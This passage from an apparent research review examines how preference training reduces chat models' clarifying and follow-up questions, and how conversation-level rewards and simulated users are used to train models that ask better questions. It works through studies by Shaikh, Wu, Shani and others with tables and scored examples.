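Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version. They construct four starting models for which every measurement on a fixed set of answers is identical, but the same correction has different results. The first model's answers improve with no side effect. The second model's answers improve, but an unwanted feature also changes. In the third, an unwanted feature changes and the answers are no better, and in the fourth, the answers get worse. Adding more answers or features to the test doesn't help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in the test.

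Fixed tests can still be useful, although the theorem shows that they can't guarantee success. The researchers cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on fixed pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with how well PPO turned out. To tell the four results apart, developers have to train one chat model with the correction and another without it, then compare the quality of their answers and every other feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

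They looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported all of it. In 5, answer quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for 2 of these comes from the researchers' own re-tests. Another 12, including those by Shen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, reported better answers but did not track the other features fully enough to rule out a substitution. The other 13 did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of the trained model's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained model's confidence. The standard is demanding, and a work that misses it may still describe a good method.

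### A shorter answer is still a one-shot answer

A correction can shorten a model's answer without making the model ask what the user needs, as one of Shen and colleagues' examples shows. A user has heard that stretching after waking up is healthy, feels "a bit lost", and wants to know which stretches to do. The model trained with ordinary PPO and the corrected model both reply that this depends on the user's goals, but neither asks what those goals are. The ordinary PPO model describes three stretches, while the corrected model describes five in an answer about a tenth shorter.

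The photo example suggests that this is what a length penalty should be expected to do. Suppose the model could deal with all three phone situations in 150 words instead of 400. As before, a right answer is worth 1 point, and the 60-word answer covers only the likeliest situation, which has a probability of 0.5. With a total penalty of q points per 100 words, the average scores are:

- 1 − 1.5q for the compressed answer to all three situations
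- 0.5 − 0.6q for the answer to the likeliest one
- −0.1q for the ten-word clarifying question

The compressed answer scores highest until q reaches about 0.56. From there to 1, the guess scores highest, even though it fails half of the users. Above 1, the question scores higher than the guess, as before, but an empty message would score higher than either. Raising the penalty therefore removes padding first and then useful cases, and it never makes the question the best message.

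In the range where guessing scores higher, the model would give shorter answers that are more often wrong for the person asking, and nothing would push it to sound less sure. The TriviaQA result is similar but must have a different cause, because trivia questions are rarely ambiguous.

Some criteria reward completeness without mentioning length. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on training with rubrics, in which about 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer met by including something. Answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer. Judges who did not use the rubric rated the trained model above its starting version on completeness, but below it on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training run, but length grew in it because the reward favoured including more, and subtracting a penalty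 for length would leave that incentive in place.

Developers can also ask for brevity without changing the reward. They can include the request in written rules for the model's behaviour or in a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Some also offer a verbosity setting to people who build products on the model. These controls handle differences between uses better than a length penalty does, since someone listening to a voice assistant needs a shorter reply than someone reading a reference guide.

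But an instruction to be brief doesn't specify how a model should handle an unclear request. If a user asked how to move photos and the model had a 60-word limit, it could answer for the most likely phone, cover each situation in one sentence, or ask which situation applies. If raters compared those three replies as single messages, the clarifying question would still look the least complete.

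## Clarifying questions: what preference training removes from conversation

If raters mark down clarifying questions because they look incomplete, preference training should make models ask fewer of them. Researchers have tested this by having models continue conversations between people, and by counting the models' questions at successive stages of training.

### Common ground and grounding acts

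Common ground is what the people in a conversation mutually know, believe and assume. Someone who writes "it won't turn on" relies on the reader knowing that "it" is the old phone. People check and extend their common ground as they talk, through moves that linguists call grounding acts. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, study three of them, with examples from human conversations:

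- A clarifying question checks the meaning of something already said. A student told an English teacher that she was the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor, and the teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A follow-up question asks for more information. Someone was sad that friends at work were upset about their leaving for another job, and the supporter asked, "Are you happy about the new position?"
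- An acknowledgement shows understanding. When someone wished they could give more to charity, the other person replied, "I know what you mean!"

You can tell a clarifying question from a follow-up by putting "O.K." in front of it. "O.K., do you mean the old phone?" sounds odd because "O.K." implies that the speaker has already understood, so this is a clarifying question. "O.K., do you have trouble falling asleep?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. By this test, many of the questions that would help a chat model give better advice are follow-ups, because the request is clear but the person's situation is not.

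### How often models ask, compared with people

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three datasets. In each conversation, one person acts as the expert, such as a crowdworker giving emotional support, an English teacher, or someone asking for a donation to charity. At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and generated messages.

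On average, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than the people to use a grounding act. The table shows the share of messages with each act.

| Conversations | Follow-up: people | Follow-up: GPT-3.5 | Clarifying: people | Clarifying: GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: people | Acknowledgement: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Teaching | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 16.6% | 5.7% |
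| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 6.1% | 1.8% |

The size of the gap depends on the act and the setting. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did, but much less often than the supporters. Even people asked clarifying questions in at most about four messages in a hundred, so a model that never asks one differs from them by no more than that. Part of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the length of GPT-3.5's messages, because a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. "I understand" followed by a paragraph of advice did not count.

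The researchers also checked whether GPT-3.5 used grounding acts at the same points as the human experts. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.11 for both follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and almost zero for clarifying questions. Human counsellors matched each other much more closely than the model matched the experts, though still not fully. When they independently wrote the next message in 50 emotional-support conversations, their kappa was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgements.

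### What changes during preference training

GPT-3.5 Instruct, an OpenAI model trained by an older method, asked follow-up questions in 29% of emotional-support messages, about as often as people. The ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 asked them in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. This fits the idea that newer training discourages questions, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about that training for others to identify the cause.

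Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of example conversations, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference comparisons. They saved ten versions during each stage and tested them all on the emotional-support conversations.

Supervised fine-tuning had no measurable effect on agreement with people. During DPO, agreement fell as the number of training steps rose, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions. The correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far. All ten versions come from a single training run, and DPO began from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement. If that version scored well partly by luck, later versions would tend to score lower even if DPO had no effect.

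The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that another team had trained on human feedback data, including HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each model used each act in emotional-support messages, and the brackets show the model's agreement with people.

| Model | Follow-up | Clarifying | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 20.0% (0.18) | 0.5% (0.12) | 12.1% (0.27) |
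| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 0.9% (0.10) | 19.1% (0.19) |
| Llama 7B, pre-trained only | 15.6% (0.18) | 3.0% (0.14) | 15.3% (0.23) |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 15.2% (0.19) | 2.2% (0.14) | 16.7% (0.29) |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 2.1% (0.05) | 16.1% (0.18) |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned, then PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 2.6% (0.07) | 14.1% (0.20) |

Preference training lowered agreement with the human supporters for every act in both families of models, by about 40% on average for Llama. It also reduced follow-up questions in all three comparisons. Mistral used more acknowledgements and clarifying questions after DPO, but its agreement on both still fell, so it was using them more often at points where the human supporters did not.

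The evidence on clarifying questions is weak because the models ask so few of them. The test covers roughly 1,100 messages, so Mistral's increase from 0.5% to 0.9% is only about five messages. Llama's biggest drop in clarifying questions came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and PPO partly reversed it. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that preference training makes models ask fewer follow-up questions and time their grounding acts less like humans do.

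The preference data may be one cause. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of dispreferred ones, so an answer with a question was preferred about 43% of the time. This count includes every kind of question, even rhetorical ones. The labels also came from an AI judge, so they aren't direct evidence that human raters dislike questions. The earlier finding that Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured direct advice over clarifying questions in HH-RLHF is better evidence about people.

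Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that wins 43% of the time scores about 0.3 lower than its rival. With a KL weight of 0.1, full optimisation would cut the share of messages containing a question from 20% to about 1%. Mistral's follow-up questions fell only to 16%. UltraFeedback's prompts may be too different from emotional-support conversations for the preference to carry over fully, and training may have stopped well short of the optimum.

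Preference ratings can't account for the whole gap between models and people in how often they ask questions. Before any fine-tuning, only 15.6% of Llama 7B's messages contained follow-up questions, and about three quarters of its final gap with people already existed. Questions were also uncommon in the fine-tuning examples, appearing in 11.83% of UltraChat samples, so a model trained on such examples has already learned to use questions rarely by the time raters compare its answers.

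### What happens in conversations with real users

The emotional-support and persuasion conversations were between crowdworkers, and GPT-3.5 only stood in for one of them. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead examined logs from WildChat, a public research dataset of people's conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini did most of the labelling.

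The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. The people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the models' rate alone doesn't show that they clarify too little. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. MultiWOZ's tasks differ from those in the logs, so part of this contrast may come from what users wanted.

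The researchers also counted over-responses, messages that give more than the other person reasonably asked for and answer likely follow-ups in advance. These made up 45% of the models' turns, compared with 5% for people playing an assistant. This is probably the most direct measurement of all-in-one answers in real use, and it shows models writing more where a human assistant would ask a question.

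Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message repaired or reworded an earlier one rose from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% if the user's previous message had done so. Early misunderstandings may make later ones more likely, but a hard task could also cause several in a row.

Shaikh and colleagues compared models directly with RIFTS, their benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. The expected response to each message is a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a direct answer. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave the expected kind of response 23% of the time on average. They did so 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was.

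The expected responses are debatable, however. The researchers selected the messages with a model trained to predict how the user would continue, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. One message that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", which many people would want answered straight away. The low scores are good evidence that models rarely ask first, but weaker evidence that they should have asked in every case.

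The 2025 study also suggests a cause other than raters. Language models tend to carry out instructions directly even when they haven't been trained to, probably because pre-training text contains so many instructional articles. This is consistent with the gap in follow-up questions that Llama 7B already had before fine-tuning.

### Questions in the wrong places

A prompt can make a model ask more questions without making it much better at choosing when to ask. In the 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify ambiguities, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge feelings, but not to overuse these strategies. The share of its emotional-support messages with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, but its agreement with people on when to ask them improved only to 0.26. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but their placement was slightly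 worse than chance.

Models can also ask many questions without resolving anything. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can work out which object a user means. Without training for the task, the model asked something in 51.9% of the conversations that needed no question, but asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else. Simply counting questions would not distinguish these offers from a question about which item the user wanted.

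*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues that start with an ambiguous request. At each turn, the model had to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. The simulated users replying to it could be precise, vague, off topic, contradictory, factually wrong, or unwilling to clarify.

The researchers conclude that models answer too early, especially later in a dialogue. Average accuracy across the ten models was 77% on the first turn and 49% on the third, and the smallest Qwen model tested fell from 87% to 21%. Dialogues reached a third turn only when the user was vague, off-topic, contradictory or wrong, and in these the model generally needed to ask another question.

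In the same study, models also made the opposite mistake of asking when they should have answered. When the user had refused to clarify, they correctly chose to answer only 44% of the time on average. Even after a precise reply, they answered only 66% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 37% of the time. They did better with the four unhelpful kinds of user, correctly choosing to ask about 78% of the time. Being made to choose between asking and answering may lead models to ask more than they would in an ordinary chat. Still, a general reluctance to ask can't explain why they kept questioning users who had already replied clearly.

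*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole dialogue to capture both mistakes. A model gains 1 point for identifying what the user meant, then loses points for every token it writes and for unhelpful questions, including any asked after the meaning is clear. The researchers compare its total with that of a reference strategy for the same request. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in how efficiently they reached an answer and when they stopped asking. A model that asks more often is therefore not necessarily better at finding out what people want.

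### Doing worse over several turns is a separate problem

Models also make more mistakes when a user reveals a task gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

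Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the gradual version. The researchers also put all the pieces into a single message, to separate the effect of spreading them out from that of rewording the task. In the gradual version, the models' best attempts were slightly worse, but the main change was a much wider gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task. They often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily.

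These mistakes could follow from a habit of one-shot answering, and the researchers list overly long replies among the causes. But they tested finished models, so they can't show whether preference training produced the habit. Models also gain little by asking a good question in this set-up, because the simulated user reveals at most one piece at a time.

More recent models still have the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from the same benchmark. Spreading a task over several turns lowered mean accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%. On coding tasks, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn version, including those in which the user proposed a change and then rejected it. GPT-5.6's accuracy on database queries fell from 94% to 43%.

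Two extra messages in which the user checked a requirement, without changing the task, lowered mean accuracy by another 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 88% to 58% on coding. If a model's own clarifying question lowers accuracy in a similar way, the extra turn could cancel part of the benefit of the user's reply. For a model with this weakness, answering at once may sometimes be safer, whatever raters prefer.

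The multi-turn losses are not evidence that human ratings discourage questions, because a model can be good at asking questions but bad at keeping track of a long conversation, or the reverse. Missing training data could also explain the losses. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TURNWISE* that open training recipes consist mainly of single-turn examples. They compare a model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request sent alone. An AI judge picks the better one, so a win rate below 50% for the in-conversation reply means that the conversation made the model's replies worse. GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%.

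The researchers then added 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Adding them to supervised fine-tuning raised its win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%, and adding them to preference training raised it from 35.0% to 41.2%. So more multi-turn data reduced the loss without any change to how raters judge answers. Chen and colleagues also raised mean accuracy across four models by 10.8 points without new human ratings, by training each model to answer at the end of a dialogue as it would if it had received the complete task in one message.

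The Olmo results also count against the idea that rating single answers causes the loss. Preference training on single-turn comparisons alone gave a win rate of 35.0%, higher than the 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. However, the test used one small model and an AI judge, and every request in the benchmark makes sense by itself. The model therefore had little reason to ask clarifying questions, and the scores don't show whether preference training made it less likely to ask them.

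## Rating a conversation instead of a message

A conversation-level reward scores a message partly on how the rest of the conversation goes, so it can reward a clarifying question for the answer that question makes possible. Researchers have trained models with such rewards since at least 2024, mostly using language models in place of both human users and human raters.

### What each kind of rating rewards

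Write h for the conversation so far, m for the model's next message and f for everything that follows it. The two kinds of reward are

next-message reward = r(h, m)

conversation-level reward = average over f of R(h, m, f)

The average covers the ways the conversation might continue after m, each weighted by its likelihood. That likelihood depends on the user and the model's later messages, so a good question is worth little if the model can't use the reply.

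People use "multi-turn training" for three different practices:

- Rating each message with its history. The rater sees the earlier turns but no later ones, so this is still a next-message reward.
- Rating a finished conversation. One judgement covers every message in it, which gives a useful question credit for the result but gives the same credit to everything else the model wrote.
- Rating a message by the turns it leads to. Someone, or a simulator, continues the conversation from each candidate message, and the rater compares the results. This gives credit to a particular message but requires several conversations for each decision.

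### The photo question scored over a conversation

In the photo example, the clarifying question came last by a wide margin when a rater saw only one message. Suppose instead that a solved request earns 1 point, minus a penalty for every 100 words the user reads and another for every extra turn. If the model first gives the wrong short answer, the user replies with a correction that fully identifies the situation, and the model then sends the right 60-word answer. If the model first asks the clarifying question, the user answers it and receives the same 60-word answer.

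| First message | Average words read | Average extra turns | Score at 0.1 per 100 words and 0.1 per turn | Score at 0.02 per 100 words and 0.2 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the likeliest reading | 90 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.882 |
| Clarifying question | 70 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.786 |
| Answer to all three readings | 400 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

With the first set of penalties, the long answer drops from first place to last. The second set penalizes reading lightly and extra turns heavily, so the long answer is the best one to give. The short answer beats the long one whenever an extra turn carries a smaller penalty than reading 620 words, and the question beats the long one whenever a turn carries a smaller penalty than reading 330.

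How fast text appears affects these penalties, as Schulman suggested. Suppose it appears at five words a second and the user reads along, so that 100 words take 20 seconds. If typing a reply and waiting for the next message also takes 20 seconds, the two penalties are equal, as in the first set. If the whole answer appears at once, the user might skim it at 25 words a second, or 4 seconds per 100 words. If a turn takes 40 seconds, its penalty is then ten times the penalty for 100 words, as in the second set. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that faster models make long answers more reasonable. Voice assistants are different, because a listener can't skim.

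Even over a whole conversation, the question doesn't do better than the short guess under either set of charges. It would do better only if the charge for a turn were less than the charge for reading 40 words. The guess does well because half the users need nothing more, and the others take only one extra turn and read 60 extra words.

That is a generous assumption about wrong answers, because someone who follows the wrong steps may spend ten minutes in a settings menu before writing back. With the first set of charges, asking the question scores highest if the charge for a failed attempt is more than 0.06 points. It also scores highest, barely, if users say only that the steps didn't work, because the model then has to guess again, which lowers the short answer's score to 0.828. Scoring the conversation therefore removes the automatic penalty for asking, but asking is best only when wrong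 guesses waste a lot of the user's time or are hard to correct.

### Letting simulated users answer the question first

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models seldom ask because annotators rank only the next message. They suggest letting annotators reply to a clarifying question and see the resulting answer before choosing. Their experiment uses simulated annotators and short factual questions, most of which came from Google searches:

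1. The researchers take a question to which people had given one or more correct answers, often because they understood it differently. Each answer represents one simulated user.
2. Fine-tuned models write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. For each clarifying question, another model writes the reply that each user would give.
4. An answering model reads the exchange and gives each user a final answer.
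5. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

Suppose two users ask about "football", and one means soccer while the other means American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies only one of them, so it scores 0.5, while a clarifying question that leads both to the right answer scores 1.

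The researchers turned these scores into preference pairs and trained three small models with DPO. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well a system's answers match the answers people expected.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuned only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO on single-message scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
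| Always asks, DPO on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, fine-tuned only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Asks or answers, DPO on simulated outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two DPO systems that always ask a question, because they learned from the same candidate questions and differed only in the source of their preference labels. Labels based on simulated outcomes raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over labels from an ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that looking one exchange ahead helps identify useful questions.

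The simulation is weaker evidence about real users because the simulator knows the answer each user expects, whereas someone who asks who won a tournament doesn't know the winner. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still give hints. Llama 2's F1 also rose from 25.4 to 38.3 on unambiguous questions, where there should have been little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers more generally, but hints from the simulator could explain some of the gain.

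The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. When Llama 2 could either answer directly or ask a clarifying question first, it answered directly 44% of the time and reached an F1 of 24.3. Choosing at random, at the same rate, gave 23.4. Llama 2's choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### CollabLLM: looking several turns ahead

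Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the same idea to longer conversations about writing documents, coding and mathematics. At a given point in a conversation, their model writes a candidate message. GPT-4o-mini then plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The candidate's reward is the average score of several such continuations:

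R(conversation) = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score measures the final result, for instance by running tests on the code. The token count covers what the user reads and writes, and λ sets the penalty per token. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The token penalty can't exceed 1, so a conversation that has reached this limit can grow longer without further penalty.

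In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words and punctuation marks. One reply supplies code straight away, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks which tokeniser to use and how to handle errors. An AI judge rating the helpfulness of each message preferred the code, but when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, the question received a much higher reward than the code. Schulman's explanation would predict this reversal.

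The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with these rewards. In simulated mathematics conversations, online DPO training raised accuracy from 11.0% to 16.5% and cut the average conversation from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. On document tasks, rewards that accounted for later messages also worked better than a reward based only on the immediate message, even when that reward included efficiency and interactivity, so the benefit didn't come only from adding a length penalty.

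Wu and colleagues also ran a study with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns with the original Llama model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants did not know which model they were using. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and participants spent 10.4% less time.

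CollabLLM saved participants 15.6% of their time compared with the model told to ask questions. Together, these figures imply that telling the original model to ask questions made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that this version kept repeating the same questions. CollabLLM's advantage therefore seems to come from asking better questions, or using the replies better, rather than just asking more.

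The study can't show how much of the advantage came from looking ahead, because none of the three assistants had received the same amount of training with a next-message reward. The eight-turn minimum also prevented anyone from finishing after one complete answer. People writing a personal statement probably expect a discussion, so the result may not apply to someone who wants to move photos.

CollabLLM also asked more needless questions. The coding version was tested on reading comprehension without further training. It asked for clarification on 28% of the clear questions, up from 10% for the original Llama, and on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. Some participants in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

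### Preferences between whole conversations

A task score requires someone to define success in advance. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, instead use judgements of which of two complete conversations is better. One reason they give is that a clarifying question is hard to rate on its own.

In their method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), the current model holds two conversations from the same starting point. A preference model, trained beforehand on comparisons of finished conversations, estimates which one a judge would prefer. At each turn, another model estimates how likely the conversation is to be preferred once it is finished. Training makes the model more likely to write messages that raise this estimate, even if the benefit comes several turns later. In a simplified setting, the researchers prove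 that this process converges on a Nash equilibrium, meaning a model that no alternative would beat more than half the time. The proof allows for a KL penalty.

The researchers compared all three rating practices on conversations between a simulated teacher and student, using models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. For one version, an AI judge rated alternative messages by predicting their effect on the conversation. For another, the researchers continued the conversation from each message and had the judge compare the outcomes. The remaining versions learned from comparisons of complete conversations.

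With ordinary RLHF, the version trained on complete conversations beat the one trained on imagined effects 60% of the time and the one trained on simulated outcomes 59%. MTPO did slightly better, at 61% and 60%. Surprisingly, simulating the outcomes of single messages did no better than asking the judge to imagine them.

Shani and colleagues suggest that these outcomes became outdated as training changed the model. A question that was useless to an early version might become valuable once the model had learned to use the reply. Wu and colleagues' online methods partly avoid this problem by running new simulations with the current model. Their online DPO version did slightly better than the offline one on all three tasks, though in a different setting from Shani and colleagues'.

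An AI judge supplied both the training preferences and the final comparisons in the teaching experiment. The results show that conversation-level training can improve how the teacher does in that judge's comparisons, but they don't show that people would learn more from it. The experiment also didn't measure how often the teacher asked clarifying questions.

### Finding the turn that helped, and paying for the search

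A single score for a finished conversation doesn't show which message deserves the credit. If a model asks which phone the user has, adds a pointless compliment and then solves the problem, all three parts share the reward. Over many conversations, the useful question should appear more often in successes than the compliment does, but the model may need many examples to learn the difference.

Comparing every possible message at every turn would solve this, but the number of conversations grows exponentially with the number of turns, as *MICA* (2026) points out. Four alternatives at each of five turns produce 1,024 possible conversations. *MICA*'s method for emotional-support dialogues instead combines an immediate score for each message with an estimate of how the rest of the conversation will go.

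Other recent methods try to measure what a question contributed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for how well it draws out the missing fact and adds a bonus at the end that governs when to ask. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives a score for each turn from the final outcome. In one mathematics tutoring conversation, it scored the model's first response highest from the 20th training step onwards, which the researchers link to the value of resolving ambiguity early.

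Simulation also takes a lot of compute when a user model has to reply during every training step. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) proposes mapping out possible questions and their consequences beforehand. The reward for each question reflects both the information it brings in immediately and the value of what can follow. Training then needs no live simulator, but the model can learn only from the conversations mapped out in advance.

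Human raters could replace the simulator, but they would need much more time. Wu and colleagues paid participants $10 for conversations that averaged 28.4 minutes. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons between two conversations would cost $2 million and take about 95,000 hours. A large laboratory could afford the $2 million, but it would need new conversations as its model changed. Ratings of single messages are therefore attractive even to developers who know what those ratings leave out.

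### Do simulated users behave like people?

A language model told to play a user tends to be more cooperative, clear and predictable than real people, who skip steps, phrase things confusingly and lose patience. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this difference matters by training otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users.

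One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. In both cases, two AI judges scored the finished conversation from 0 to 10. The judges had access to the user's underlying goal, but the assistant did not. The researchers trained the assistants with GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks for at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two assistants, chose one and continued from it. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original model, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant.

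Tests with the simulators alone would have made the role-playing method look much better. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, up from 68.5 for the original model. With the simulator based on real users, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. A larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant only when it was trained on real users' messages.

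These results don't fully explain CollabLLM's success with people, since Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing simulator. The studies differ in model size, reward and method of comparison. Suh and colleagues asked participants to choose between two messages at every turn, without seeing how the conversation would have continued after the rejected one. Their human evaluation therefore still has part of the problem that conversation-level training is meant to solve.

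Participants praised the better assistant for being comprehensive and well organised, but some found its replies too long. Its reward was based on the judged quality of the whole conversation, so complete answers could still increase it. Rewarding whole conversations makes answers shorter only if the scoring accounts for the user's effort or the judge happens to dislike extra text.

Simulated users may also have clearer goals than real users do. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) argues that methods such as CollabLLM assume the user has a complete goal that the model can uncover by asking questions. Someone writing a personal statement may not know what tone they want until they have seen a draft. Showing them two contrasting openings could help more than asking about tone, but a model wouldn't learn to do this from a simulated user with a fixed goal.

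### Asking well is only part of the task

A model can learn when to ask a clarifying question and still get the final answer wrong. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two models on conversations about financial documents. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. Afterwards, Llama 3 8B correctly chose to ask 68% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 71% of the time, with almost no loss on clear requests. But when the models correctly chose to ask, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%.

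Su and Healey blame poor use of the user's reply. Their measure also counts cases in which the model asked about the wrong thing and so got no useful information from the simulated user. The two failures need different remedies, and the 28% and 18% figures don't separate them. The test also covers only one financial benchmark, in which many answers require calculation.

This matters for the photo example, which assumes that the model always succeeds once it knows the situation. With the first set of penalties, asking a question scores the probability that the final answer works, minus 0.17. If that probability is below 77%, asking scores lower than a long answer that always works. A developer who rewards questions without improving the answers that follow could make a model slower without making it more useful.

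Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, use a reward similar to the one in the photo example. It equals the task score minus 0.01 times a measure of effort, which combines the number of user turns with the length of both sides' messages. Before showing a draft, their model predicts the user's response and revises the draft if it predicts a complaint. It can also ask a question when it needs information only the user has.

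With the same reward, training the model to predict users' replies cut the number of replies by 8% on coding and 17% on writing, while task scores rose. Encouraging the model to ask more questions lowered task scores in mathematics, coding and writing. These tests used only simulated users, but they suggest that a model can predict some corrections well enough to make them before it replies, without asking a question or giving a wrong answer first.

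Ta and colleagues, who score whole dialogues, measure a model's shortfall as regret:

regret = reference strategy's reward − model's reward

The reference strategy uses the benchmark's list of possible meanings and the questions that distinguish them. In the photo example, if the reference is the best of the three messages, the long answer has a regret of 0.26 under the first set of charges and zero under the second. The question has a regret of 0.03 under the first set and 0.134 under the second. Regret measures how much a model loses by using one style everywhere.

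In their tests, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the user's meaning almost equally often, in 79.3% and 79.5% of dialogues. But GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.66 with 1.2 questioning turns, while Llama 4 Scout earned only 0.44 with 2.1. The researchers also rescale regret so that 0 matches the reference strategy and 1 matches the best immediate answer. On this scale, GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 and Llama 4 Scout 0.97, so even with its extra questions, Llama 4 Scout did barely better than the best immediate answer.

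The ranking depends on what the benchmark penalizes, and it has no separate penalty for the user's time when a question is useful. If the photo example had no penalty for extra turns, the clarifying question would always beat the short guess. Regret can show that a model asks questions badly by a given standard, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the user's time.

### Rewards for keeping people talking

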